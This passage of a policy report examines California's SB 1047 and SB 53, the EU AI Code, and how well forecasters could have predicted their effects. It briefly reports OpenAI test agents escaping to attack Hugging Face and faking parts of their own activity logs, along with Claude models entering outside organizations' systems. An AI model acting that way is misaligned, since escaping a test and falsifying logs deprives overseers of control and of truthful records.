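Audits might have helped too. Outside researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research studied the attack with OpenAI's permission and on its terms. They looked at 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits, but the auditor would mainly have checked whether the company followed its own safety protocol, and the first audit might not have been finished by July.

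Other duties would have mattered less. The bill required protection against people stealing or misusing a model, but in this case the model itself got out. A duty to be able to shut a model down does not help a company that has not noticed the problem. The duties to test a model and limit its risks before release would not have applied to a model that OpenAI was only testing.

| Incident | Case that SB 1047 would have touched it | Case that it would not |
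|---|---|---|
| Spying campaign with Claude, 2025 | Anthropic would have had to test for misuse and take reasonable care before release | Anthropic already had a safety policy, and the damage was far below a critical harm |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website, May 2026 | The state might have learned about it within 72 hours | Hijacking one website may not raise the risk of a critical harm |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, July 2026 | The models acted on their own, and an audit might have found weak monitoring | The duties before release did not cover internal tests |
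| Claude models enter three organizations' systems | An auditor might have checked the test environment | Anthropic found the cases only when it reviewed old tests, so it could not have reported them at the time |
| OpenAI agents contact US government websites | A report could have prompted an earlier search for similar cases | Unexpected contact with a website is a long way from mass casualties |

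SB 1047 could also have led to larger penalties than SB 53, whose maximum is $1 million. If a court had found that OpenAI broke SB 1047 and that this caused a loss of property, the maximum for a model trained with $1 billion of computing would have been $100 million.

Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, both California Democrats in Congress, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna still wants a federal regulator instead. Most of the others who signed the letter to Newsom declined to comment or did not reply. Newsom's office pointed out that he had signed SB 53, which it said "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs."

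### SB 53's first year

The Hugging Face attack was the first serious test of SB 53's reporting rule, and state officials decided the rule did not apply. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold." Under SB 53, loss of control over a model must be reported only if it causes death or injury. Bargaining over the bill in 2025 had narrowed the list of reportable incidents, so the law no longer required the kind of report that would have been most useful a year later.

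The law's clause on deception came closest to covering the attack, because OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The clause exempts deception only in tests designed to provoke it, and the agents were taking a hacking test, so the exemption does not clearly apply. The deception must also materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, and it is unclear whether the faked logs did.

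The office says that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law for dealing with "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms." That fairly described the choice in 2025, but escaped agents have been a demonstrated risk since the summer of 2026, and the law still does not require companies to report most escapes.

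It is hard to tell how well companies comply with the rest of SB 53. In December 2025, Anthropic published the safety plan that the law requires. Large developers also send the state summaries of internal risks, normally every three months according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but these are confidential. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

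Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had predicted this in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The group warned that California had no systematic way to check compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom saying that the law "does a little, not enough."

The number of incident reports is also unknown. The public cannot get the reports through records requests, according to CalMatters, and companies can redact trade secrets even from the copies sent to legislators and the governor. The Office of Emergency Services will publish its first summary in 2027, so no one can check 2025 predictions about how many reports the law would produce before then.

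SB 53's penalties have played no visible part in the response to the attack. Bonta opened an investigation in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. He sued the company on 16 November for creating a public nuisance and violating California's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He called the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

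Bonta wants the court to order better safeguards and fine OpenAI up to $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). The maximum fine would be $200,000 if each of the 80 incidents counts as one violation, but $44 million for the Hugging Face attack alone if each of the agents' 17,600 actions in it counts.

The lawsuit partly supports Kohler and Klaus, who argued in 2024 that people could sue careless developers under existing law. But the state sued four months after the attack and must persuade a court that general rules about nuisances and unfair business apply to an AI test. A law that specifically covered testing would have made the case simpler.

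### Changes after the incidents

On 22 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to protect against models that try to get around internal security. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* called this "a surprising 180." Diario TI was more cautious, because OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom had asked for consistent rules without naming SB 53.

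The request is also some evidence for the prediction that safety duties would be "not onerous," since a company that found SB 53 very expensive would be unlikely to ask for more of it. But OpenAI had just accidentally hacked another company, so it had a strong reason to sound cooperative whatever the cost.

In February, Wiener predicted that audits might return to California law under the next governor. Newsom took a step toward them before then. On 9 September, he signed SB 813 and AB 1405, under which the state will approve organizations that evaluate AI risks and will keep a register of AI auditors. These laws mainly regulate the auditors, and the state has until 2028 to write the criteria for approving them. Newsom also ordered research into a "kill switch" for AI agents. On 18 November, California proposed further legislation, including security standards and continuing oversight of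 developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

Newsom warned that a law covering only the largest models could give people a false sense of security. SB 53 is such a law, and California kept making rules after it passed, which is some evidence against his warning. However, the new measures came after the incidents, so nobody knows whether legislators would have been as active otherwise.

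### Congress and other states

OpenAI predicted in 2024 that state laws would become a patchwork that held developers back. So far, the laws have been fairly similar. New York and Illinois followed California, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus that developers should write and publish safety plans. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that usually favors light regulation, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point." The laws still differ on some points, such as the deadline for reporting incidents. OpenAI now describes compatible state laws as a possible basis for a national standard.

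As Anthropic and Wiener predicted, Congress has not passed such a standard. In September 2026, Bonta and a bipartisan group of attorneys general asked Congress to regulate large AI models immediately, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The federal government has instead tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. At the end of September, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed safety principles, but these are voluntary.

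### The EU Code in force

Joel Kaplan of Meta predicted that the Code would throttle the release of frontier models in Europe. Some companies have withheld products there, but it is hard to say why. Meta released Llama 4 three months before the final Code, under a license that barred people and companies based in the EU from using the models directly. In 2024, Apple delayed its AI features in the EU and blamed a competition law, the Digital Markets Act. To test Kaplan's prediction, somebody would have to list the models that companies launched elsewhere after August 2025, check how long each took to reach Europe, and separate the Code's effect from the effects of privacy and competition law.

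Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with €20 billion in revenue could be fined up to €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. In one set, the office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation, and how they monitor the use of their models. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had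 not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the office.

The second set gives some support to the Commission's prediction that cooperating companies would have an easier time. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, also describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. But the Commission still asked OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the Code, for information about their agents' attacks, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Euronews report that the two companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient.

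The Commission may not have the power to punish either company for the attacks. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this exempts the incidents. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act does not apply during testing but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market. He said this had happened with Hugging Face. By mid-October, the Commission had not found a violation or imposed a penalty. If its interpretation prevails, the Act will cover an attack that California officials said OpenAI did not have to report.

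## How well could forecasters have predicted the effects in advance?

In August 2024, a good forecasting team could have given lawmakers useful estimates of whether Newsom would veto SB 1047, roughly what audits would cost, and whether many AI companies would leave California within a few years. It could not have reliably estimated how much the bill would lower the chance of a catastrophe. Some people made forecasts about SB 1047 at the time, but most were betting on whether it would become law. The markets about its effects were small and used play money.

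### How a team would have worked

A team starts by turning claims into questions that someone can resolve. For example, the earlier table of rewritten predictions turns Encina's forecast, which CalChamber publicized, into the question of whether at least 7 of the 32 California companies on Forbes's 2024 list would close or leave the state by the end of 2027.

To get a base rate, the team could then count how many California companies on earlier Forbes lists closed or moved within about three years. Suppose 8 in 100 did. The team would expect two or three of the 32 to close or move whatever Newsom decided, and the chance of losing seven or more would be about 1 percent if the companies' outcomes were independent. But a crash in AI funding would hit many of them at once, so the team should estimate a chance above 1 percent.

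The forecaster then adjusts for what is unusual about the case, and Newsom's decision needed a large adjustment. Participants in an online discussion, *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, started from his usual veto rate of about 15 percent. One of them could see why that might be too low, but knew of no evidence for a higher figure except the betting itself. Traders in *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?*, a play-money prediction market on Manifold, later gave a veto a 77 percent chance. To move from 15 to 77 percent, a forecaster needs evidence that is about 19 times as likely if Newsom is going to veto the bill as if he isn't. His public worries about a chilling effect and Pelosi's opposition could together be that strong, since governors seldom complain in public about bills they are about to sign.

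Finally, the team combines its members' estimates. Suppose five people put the chance of losing seven companies at 1, 2, 3, 5 and 40 percent. The average is about 10 percent and the median is 3 percent, so the choice of method matters a lot when an event is unlikely. Before choosing, the team should ask the fifth person what she knows. Combining estimates cancels individual mistakes but not shared ones, such as an error in Encina's study if all five had relied on it.

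### Scoring the forecasts

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so a forecaster who gave the veto 77 percent scores (0.77 − 1)², or about 0.05. Someone who stayed at 15 percent scores 0.72, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

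Forecasters get their best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who thinks a veto is 77 percent likely can expect a score of about 0.18 if she says so, and 0.23 if she says 100 percent to sound more convincing. Encina's certainty would have worsened its average score if anyone had scored it on many such claims.

As with calibration, a single score says little about skill, so the team would need an average over dozens of questions.

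### Why a conditional forecast can mislead

The difference between two conditional forecasts, one if Newsom signs and one if he vetoes, can be a badly wrong estimate of the bill's effect even when both forecasts are perfect, as in the earlier example of the train and the snow. A lawmaker would naturally ask the team for these two forecasts and treat the difference as the effect.

Suppose a bill has no effect at all on whether companies leave. The AI industry is equally likely to be strong or fragile. The governor can tell which, and he signs 90 percent of the time when it is strong and 10 percent of the time when it is fragile. Some companies leave in 5 percent of the strong cases and 40 percent of the fragile ones, whatever he does. Out of 100 such cases:

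| | Strong industry | Fragile industry | Chance that companies leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signs | 45 cases, 5 percent see departures | 5 cases, 40 percent see departures | 8.5 percent |
| Governor vetoes | 5 cases, 5 percent see departures | 45 cases, 40 percent see departures | 36.5 percent |

Company departures are more than four times as likely after a veto as after a signature. A governor who thought the veto caused the departures would sign the bill to keep companies in the state, although signing wouldn't affect whether they left. The forecasts are misleading because the governor's decision reveals something about the industry that the forecasters didn't know.

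Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has proposed a system called futarchy, in which governments would make decisions by comparing the prices of conditional bets. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he acknowledges that decision-makers want to know what each choice would cause, while the markets estimate what will happen given each choice. Dynomight writes in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that Hanson warned in 2013 that prices can be seriously distorted when the decision-makers know things that the traders do not. A year before the 2016 presidential election, a pseudonymous writer worked through an example involving that election in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*.

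There is some evidence that this happens in practice. In the mid-2000s, Ford ran internal markets on whether customers would like certain features if the company tested them. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz later found that prices were far too optimistic for all but the most promising features. The essay *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* suggests that traders assumed management would test a feature only if it had some merit. But Ford may have refunded the bets on features it never tested, which could also explain the pattern.

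### Proposed remedies

In the example above, the easiest remedy is to ask about strong and fragile industries separately. A forecaster would then say 5 percent for the strong industry and 40 percent for the fragile one, with or without the bill, and the false effect would disappear. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, dynomight describes this approach but dislikes it because it works only if forecasters account for everything that influences both the decision and the outcome, and for nothing that the decision changes. For SB 1047, they would have had to account for at least the health of the industry, the state budget, recent AI incidents and Newsom's political plans.

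A forecaster could ask whether companies would leave California in 2026 if Newsom signed SB 1047 by 30 September 2024. The departures could not have caused his decision because they would come after it. But he might have heard privately that a company was planning to move, and that plan could influence both his decision and the departures.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson's answer is to let people who know what the decision-makers know trade in the market, and to announce the timing of the decision just before it happens. If everyone already knew that the industry was fragile, they would learn nothing new about it from Newsom's signature. In California this would have meant letting the governor's aides bet on a bill they were advising him about, which would have given them a financial interest in the outcome. It would have been better to show the forecasters the tax data and company plans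 that the aides had seen.

Another possibility is to leave some decisions to chance. dynomight describes rolling a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, everybody gets their money back and the decision-maker does as he likes. On a 20, the bets count and a coin flip decides. In the example, forecasters would give a 22.5 percent chance of departures whether the bill was signed or vetoed, which correctly shows that it has no effect on departures.

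A governor is unlikely to let chance decide a law on catastrophic risk, even one time in twenty. The team might also be working for legislators, who can't commit the governor to a random decision. A reader of *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have an EDT Flaw*, which defends Hanson's idea, raised the same problem with lawsuits, noting that someone who fears Apple will sue him can't make Apple decide at random whether to sue.

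*Futarchy is parasitic* adds two objections. The first is that the coin hardly helps if it decides only a few cases and the bets count in all of them. If the governor in the example left 5 percent of his decisions to a coin, he would sign 88 percent of the time when the industry is strong and 12 percent when it is fragile. Companies would leave after 9.2 percent of signatures and 35.8 percent of vetoes, so the false effect would shrink only from 28 percentage points to about 27.

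If bets count only when a decision is made at random, companies can cheaply use them to influence officials. The essay imagines a contractor who bids up the forecast for its own proposal. If 1 percent of decisions are random and officials otherwise follow the higher price 80 percent of the time, the contractor could risk up to about 160 times the contract's value and still expect to profit, because it would seldom lose the money. If 5 percent are random, as with one face of a 20-sided die, the limit is about 30 times. An AI company that wanted Newsom to veto SB 1047 could likewise bid up the price of "companies leave if Newsom signs."

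A governor who followed the price much less often would be safer from this, but the forecast would be of little use to him. If the price raised the company's chance of getting its way by only 5 percentage points, the limit would fall to about twice what the decision was worth to the company.

Hanson has also suggested markets in which bets count only when a vote is nearly tied, since the result is then close to random. This would not have worked for SB 1047, which passed both chambers easily before the governor alone decided to veto it. Bills in other states that pass or fail by one vote could one day provide such comparisons, although a narrow vote can have its own effects, such as a push to repeal the law.

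Changing the payouts doesn't solve the problem either. dynomight offers a proof for markets that cancel bets whenever the final price is too low. Suppose two traders disagree about what the decision would do, but only in situations where the market would cancel their bets. Because cancelled bets pay nobody, both traders expect the same profit from any bet and will bid the same amount, so no payout rule can reveal their disagreement.

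The remaining option is to ask directly how much signing would change the chance that companies leave if everything else stayed the same. No one can score the answer because only one of the two futures will happen. A team can partly get around this by breaking the effect into steps. For SB 1047, it could ask how many companies would need to hire new staff to comply, how many had found a qualified auditor, and whether an outside auditor would notice a flaw that the company had missed. The team could check some of those answers within a year or two, but only if the bill became law. Combining the steps into one estimate would still take judgment.

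dynomight concludes that conditional markets are worth having if people treat them like observational statistics, as one piece of information to consider skeptically.

### What people forecast at the time

Forecasters gave most of their attention to whether SB 1047 would become law. Struct's *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill?* tracks a real-money market in which 519 people traded $554,000. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 118 people answered *Will California Senate Bill 1047 be enacted before October 1, 2024?* (2024). Their final forecast was 1 percent, but the question stayed open until the day after the veto, so that figure doesn't measure their foresight. Manifold's traders provide better evidence, because they gave a veto a 77 percent chance while Newsom was still deciding.

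Even a question as simple as whether SB 1047 would become law needed careful wording, because legislators kept amending the bill. The creator of Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* promised not to count a version that was "gutted so much that it now essentially does nothing," so he would have had to judge whether an amended version fit that description.

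A few prediction markets did cover effects. On Manifold, traders gave a 12 percent chance that, if SB 1047 passed, two or more AI organizations would move significant operations out of California and cite the bill as the reason. Encina's prediction was not exactly the same, but a legislator who saw both would at least have known that some people doubted Encina.

Asking for the company's stated reason also avoids much of the problem with conditional forecasts. Hardly anyone would blame a bill that never became law, so the same probability given a veto is close to zero, and the 12 percent is roughly a forecast of the effect. But companies may not give their real reasons. A company leaving to save on taxes might blame regulation. Conversely, according to the rules of Manifold's *Will any large company leave California because of AI regulations?*, a company that split off a subsidiary to escape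 the law would avoid saying so, because admitting it would help California argue that its laws still applied.

That market covered all of 2025 and did not depend on SB 1047 passing. Early on, traders saw a 25 percent chance that AI rules would lead a large company to leave the state entirely or to move employees or computing out of it. A later copy, from after the veto, showed 4 percent. Thin trading and the passage of time explain the fall better than the veto alone does, since the early market had only 11 traders and less of 2025 was left by the later copy. If the bill had a 25 percent chance of becoming law when the first price was set, then for the veto to explain the whole fall, traders would have had to think some company was 88 percent likely to move once Newsom signed.

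Manifold's *Will SB 1047 become law?* combined two questions: whether the bill would pass, and whether Meta would release its next model, Llama 4, as open source. Traders gave these probabilities while the bill was still alive:

| | Llama 4 is open source | Llama 4 is not open source | Chance of an open Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 becomes law | 4 percent | 4 percent | 50 percent |
| SB 1047 does not become law | 71 percent | 21 percent | 77 percent |

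The 27-point gap seems to support LeCun's prediction that the bill would discourage open models. But new evidence that open models were dangerous could also explain it, since that might have made Newsom more likely to sign and Meta more cautious. The market also had only 16 traders, and rounding alone means that the 50 percent could be anything from about 44 to 56.

Meta released two Llama 4 models with their weights in April 2025 and held back the largest, Behemoth. In a later copy of the market, traders argued over whether the two released models counted as the successor to Llama 3. The larger of the two was about the same size as the biggest Llama 3 model. The rules also required an open-source license such as MIT or Apache, and Meta's license, which restricted EU users, did not qualify. The price of an open Llama 4 still rose to about 94 percent, so the traders seem to have expected the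 market's creator to ignore the license requirement.

Traders in Manifold's *If passed, will SB 1047 "cover" models/fine-tuned models* gave a 55 percent chance that the law would apply to more than ten organizations in 2029, though one trader thought the chance was closer to 80 percent. The number of organizations affects how much the bill would cost, and the staff analyses assumed a few large companies. Manifold's *If CA 1047 passes, will we see a cluster of open-source models* was about whether developers would stop just short of the threshold, and Manifold's *Assuming SB 1047 is passed, will the "compute threshold" of 10^26 flop* was about whether the state would raise the threshold before 2030.

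These markets assumed SB 1047 would become law, so the veto made them useless for measuring accuracy. The one about ten organizations closed without a result on 22 October 2024, and traders got their bets back. Only questions that assumed the bill would fail could still be scored. On one of these, traders had given a 61 percent chance that, without SB 1047, someone would release an open model before 2027 that was large enough for the bill to have covered. Settling that question will require estimating how much computing each open model used.

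Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wondered in *Mantic Monday* whether prediction markets cover the right questions. He listed some that important disagreements depend on, such as whether selling chips to China will help it win the AI race. Markets on such questions are scarce partly because the answers take so long to arrive. A bet on a veto pays out within weeks, while a bet on a law's effects ties up money for years and pays nothing if it is conditional on a decision that isn't made. Hanson's *Conditional Markets* lists thin trading and decision selection bias among the problems of these markets.

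In late 2024, a team could have forecast whether the drafters of the EU Code of Practice would meet their deadline of 2 May 2025, and how many of the ten largest providers would sign by August. It could also have forecast how many evaluators would be qualified to test models by then, which the drafters had to guess. That number did not depend much on any one official's decision, so a plain forecast would have been useful without a conditional one.

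### How accurate forecasters have been about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, has run the main studies of how well people forecast AI risk. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports on a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments, and the others were mostly specialists in particular risks. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while the median AI specialist put it at 3 percent. This gap remained even though participants had months to exchange arguments.

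The institute then tried a longer debate between people who disagreed more sharply. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024) describes how 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics spent eight weeks reading, discussing and revising their forecasts. At the end, the median worried participant gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median skeptic gave 0.12 percent. Neither group had moved much. The researchers also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups together, and found that even the best ones would close only a small part of the gap.

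The two groups agreed more about the distant future. They put the chance of a broader range of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at about 40 and 30 percent respectively. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when AI would become dangerous, which Anthropic and LeCun also disagreed about in 2024.

These forecasts will not resolve for decades, but some shorter-term ones from the 2022 tournament have resolved. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. The institute's 2026 expert panels were still underestimating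 progress.

The institute found little relationship between how accurate people had been on the short-term questions and how dangerous they thought AI was. The specialists' smaller errors on mathematics therefore don't show that they, the more worried group, are right about catastrophe.

Given the record, a forecasting team has reason to correct its forecasts of AI abilities. In August 2024, superforecasters would probably have expected dangerous hacking abilities to arrive later than they did, and Anthropic's estimate of "1-3 years" might have looked alarmist to them. Thirteen months later, attackers were using Claude for a large spying campaign.

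### Long horizons and rare events

Forecasts usually become less accurate the further ahead they are made, but how quickly depends on the subject. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock and colleagues (2023) checked forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not which borders would change. Expertise may have helped with nuclear weapons because building one takes years of visible work. Growth in training compute is also gradual and visible, and Encode Justice was right about it in 2024, but nobody has shown that the date of the first AI catastrophe is similarly predictable.

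For rare events, a long track record does not help much either. Suppose a type of accident happens in 1 percent of cases, and one forecaster always says 1 percent while another always says 0.1 percent. The second is wrong by a factor of ten, but over many cases their average Brier scores would be 0.00990 and 0.00998. Telling them apart would take thousands of cases, and a legislature that relied on the wrong one would underestimate a law's expected benefit by a factor of ten. Scoring rules that penalize extreme confidence more heavily make the difference larger, but they still work only if some accidents have happened.

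Play-money markets on AI disasters show how rough such estimates are. In Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, traders gave a 53 percent chance that by the end of 2028 AI would directly cause an incident with at least $1 billion of damage, counting each death as $10 million. They gave 55 percent for the end of 2029 and 71 percent for the end of 2030. That works out to about a 4 percent chance of an incident in 2029 if none happened earlier, and about 36 percent in 2030 if none happened by the end of 2029. There is no obvious reason for 2030 to be so much riskier, so the traders had probably not compared the two prices.

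A legislator could learn more from such a market if it had a version for each possible decision. Manifold listed a question on whether AI would cause $500 million in damage, nearly the same figure as in SB 1047, by the end of 2026 if the bill became law. But legislators would have had to treat its price with the same caution as any other conditional forecast.

Common events are much easier to predict. A team could use the 80 incidents that Bonta counted to forecast how many more agents will escape from tests in 2027, and find out within a year whether it was right.

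### AI forecasters

AI models can now make forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which asks models and people the same questions about future events, so the models cannot have seen the answers in training. In October 2025, superforecasters were more accurate than the best model, GPT-4.5, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 compared with 0.101 (lower is better). The institute projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026 if the trend continued.

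An AI that forecast those questions nearly as well as the best humans would be valuable to a legislature mainly because its forecasts are cheap. A committee with one analyst could ask for estimates on 200 narrow questions about a bill, repeat them after every amendment, and see which amendments changed the estimates. Legislators amended SB 1047 ten times in six months, and a human team would have struggled to redo that many forecasts each time.

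But most questions in such tests resolve within months and concern frequent events, such as changes in prices and published statistics. A good score is therefore weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare events or over long horizons. AI models also learn from what people write, so a model could underestimate AI progress in the same way, or count Li's argument about the shutdown requirement several times because many people repeated it.

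An AI model's conditional forecasts have the same problem as a human's. A model that has learned from past decisions will have learned that governors sign bills in some circumstances and veto them in others. Its answer to "will companies leave if Newsom signs?" could be perfect and still mislead him about the effect of signing, because the circumstances that lead him to sign may also affect whether companies leave. A model can help by listing what might influence both the decision and the outcome, but somebody still has to judge whether the list is complete.

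It is hard to test what today's models would have forecast for Newsom in 2024, because most of them were trained on text about the veto and what followed. A fair test would need a model trained only on text from before August 2024, with no access to later news.

### Which of the four quantities could they have forecast?

Forecasters in 2024 could have estimated the direct costs of SB 1047 well enough to be useful. Few companies were involved, the duties were known by late August, and past regulation gave a rough idea of how far official estimates tend to be off. They could also have given a probability that several large companies would move, as Manifold's traders did. The effect on open models and startups was much harder to predict because it depended on what a few companies, such as Meta, would do. Today's tools would make the direct cost estimates faster and cheaper, and if developers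 had to disclose what they have spent to comply with SB 53, the estimates could draw on that too.

Forecasters could have predicted only part of the risk of serious harm without the law. They could have estimated when models would gain certain hacking abilities, though their dates would probably have been too late. They could not have settled whether the chance of a catastrophe was 20 percent or 0.12 percent, and they still couldn't. They now have a record of smaller incidents, so they can reasonably forecast the next year's escapes. To forecast mass casualties from that record, they would need to know how often an escape leads to a disaster, and so far none has.

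Of the four, how much the law would lower that chance was the hardest to forecast, because it was the difference between two small and uncertain probabilities. At best, a team could have forecast intermediate steps, such as whether audits would find weaknesses. Today's forecasters could check whether companies just above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold report and fix more problems than companies just below it. But there are so few frontier developers that one unusual company could decide the result, and larger companies probably differ in other ways too.

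Lawmakers partly had to choose how far ahead to count costs and benefits, because a forecast can't settle how much effects in 2040 should matter. But the choice mattered less if the harms would come soon. Forecasters could have given a range of dates for dangerous abilities, treating early dates as more likely than most of them believed. A lawmaker in August 2024 who asked for the date by which such abilities were 50 percent likely, and then moved it slightly earlier to allow for past forecasting errors, would have been better informed than one who heard only that the danger was real or that it was science fiction.

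## Would better forecasts have changed the decisions?

Better forecasts would probably not have reversed the veto of SB 1047, but they could have changed some clauses of SB 53 and the EU Code. A forecast matters only if it is reliable enough to change which option looks best and the official is free to take that option. Officials in experiments do respond to evidence, but the effects are modest, and the policies involved were much cheaper and less controversial than a law on frontier AI.

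### What a forecast is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision turns out, on average, when the decision-maker sees a forecast first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a governor must sign or veto a bill. If the law works, the public gains 10 points, and if it doesn't, the public loses 5. She thinks it has a 25 percent chance of working. Signing is worth 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 5, or −1.25 points on average, and a veto is worth 0, so she should veto.

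Now suppose forecasters predict whether the law will work, and they are right 80 percent of the time, both for bills that would work and for bills that would fail. Out of 100 such bills, 25 would work, and the forecasters would correctly predict success for 20 of them. The other 75 would fail, and the forecasters would wrongly predict success for 15. A prediction of success would therefore be right 20 times out of 35, or 57 percent of the time. Signing after such a prediction is worth about 3.6 points on average, so the governor should sign. After a prediction of failure, the chance of success is only 8 percent, so she should veto. She would sign 35 of the 100 bills at that average gain, which makes the forecast worth 1.25 points per bill.

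If the forecasters were right only 60 percent of the time, they would predict success for 15 of the good bills and 30 of the bad ones. A prediction of success would raise the chance that a bill is good to one in three. Signing and vetoing are equally good at that probability, so the forecast would not improve the decision, even though it is more accurate than a coin toss.

| How often the forecast is right | Chance the law works after a prediction of success | Average gain from signing after that prediction | Value of the forecast per bill |
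|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 33 percent | 0 | 0 |
| 70 percent | 44 percent | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 80 percent | 57 percent | 3.6 | 1.25 |
| 90 percent | 75 percent | 6.25 | 1.9 |
| 100 percent | 100 percent | 10 | 2.5 |

Signing may also hurt the governor personally, for example by losing her the support of donors. The third column shows the largest such loss at which she would still sign after good news from each forecast. If the loss is above about 3.6 points, she will veto whatever the 80 percent forecast predicts. If it is 3 points, she will still sign after good news, but the forecast is worth only 0.2 points to her, compared with 1.25 to the public. She then has little reason to pay for the forecast or wait for it.

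If she faces no political penalty, the 80 percent forecast can change her decision only if she initially puts the chance of success between about 11 and 67 percent. Below that range she vetoes whatever the forecast, and above it she signs. Forecasts are therefore most useful to undecided people, and lobbyists and sponsors had mostly made up their minds about SB 1047 by August 2024.

### How officials respond to evidence

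*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment at a 2016 convention for Brazil's newly elected mayors. The researchers invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session about research on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. Another 937 mayors received no invitation. About 38 percent of the invited mayors attended.

Interviewers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later to ask whether they sent reminders. In the uninvited group, 32 percent did. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 20 points.

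Evidence had a good chance of influencing policy here because the letters were cheap, few people objected to them, and a mayor could start sending them without a vote or a fight with an industry. The study could not rule out that a recommendation without any evidence would have worked as well.

In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 Brazilian officials, about half of them mayors, to estimate how much early-childhood programs improve children's test scores. The officials could then give up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States to learn the result of a study. On average they were willing to give up tickets worth about $36, although most of them received the result for free. Most who saw a result moved their estimates toward it, and they moved further when the study was larger. About a quarter did not change their estimates.

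Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, looked more closely at how people use uncertain results. An ideal learner moves from her old estimate toward the new one by a fraction V₁ / (V₁ + V₂) of the distance between them, where V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the old and new estimates. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures uncertainty.

Suppose a legislator expects a law to cost each company $10 million, with a standard deviation of $4 million. A new study estimates $20 million. If the study's standard deviation is also $4 million, she should move her estimate halfway, to $15 million. If it is $8 million, she should move only a fifth of the way, to $12 million.

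Vivalt and Coville tested this on 400 people connected to the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Of these, 21 percent were policymakers and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a school program, saw invented study results, and then revised their probabilities. They paid too little attention to how precise the results were, and revised their estimates more after good news than after bad. Their final ranges were 31 percent narrower than an ideal learner's. The policymakers started out more confident than the researchers, although they knew less about the programs.

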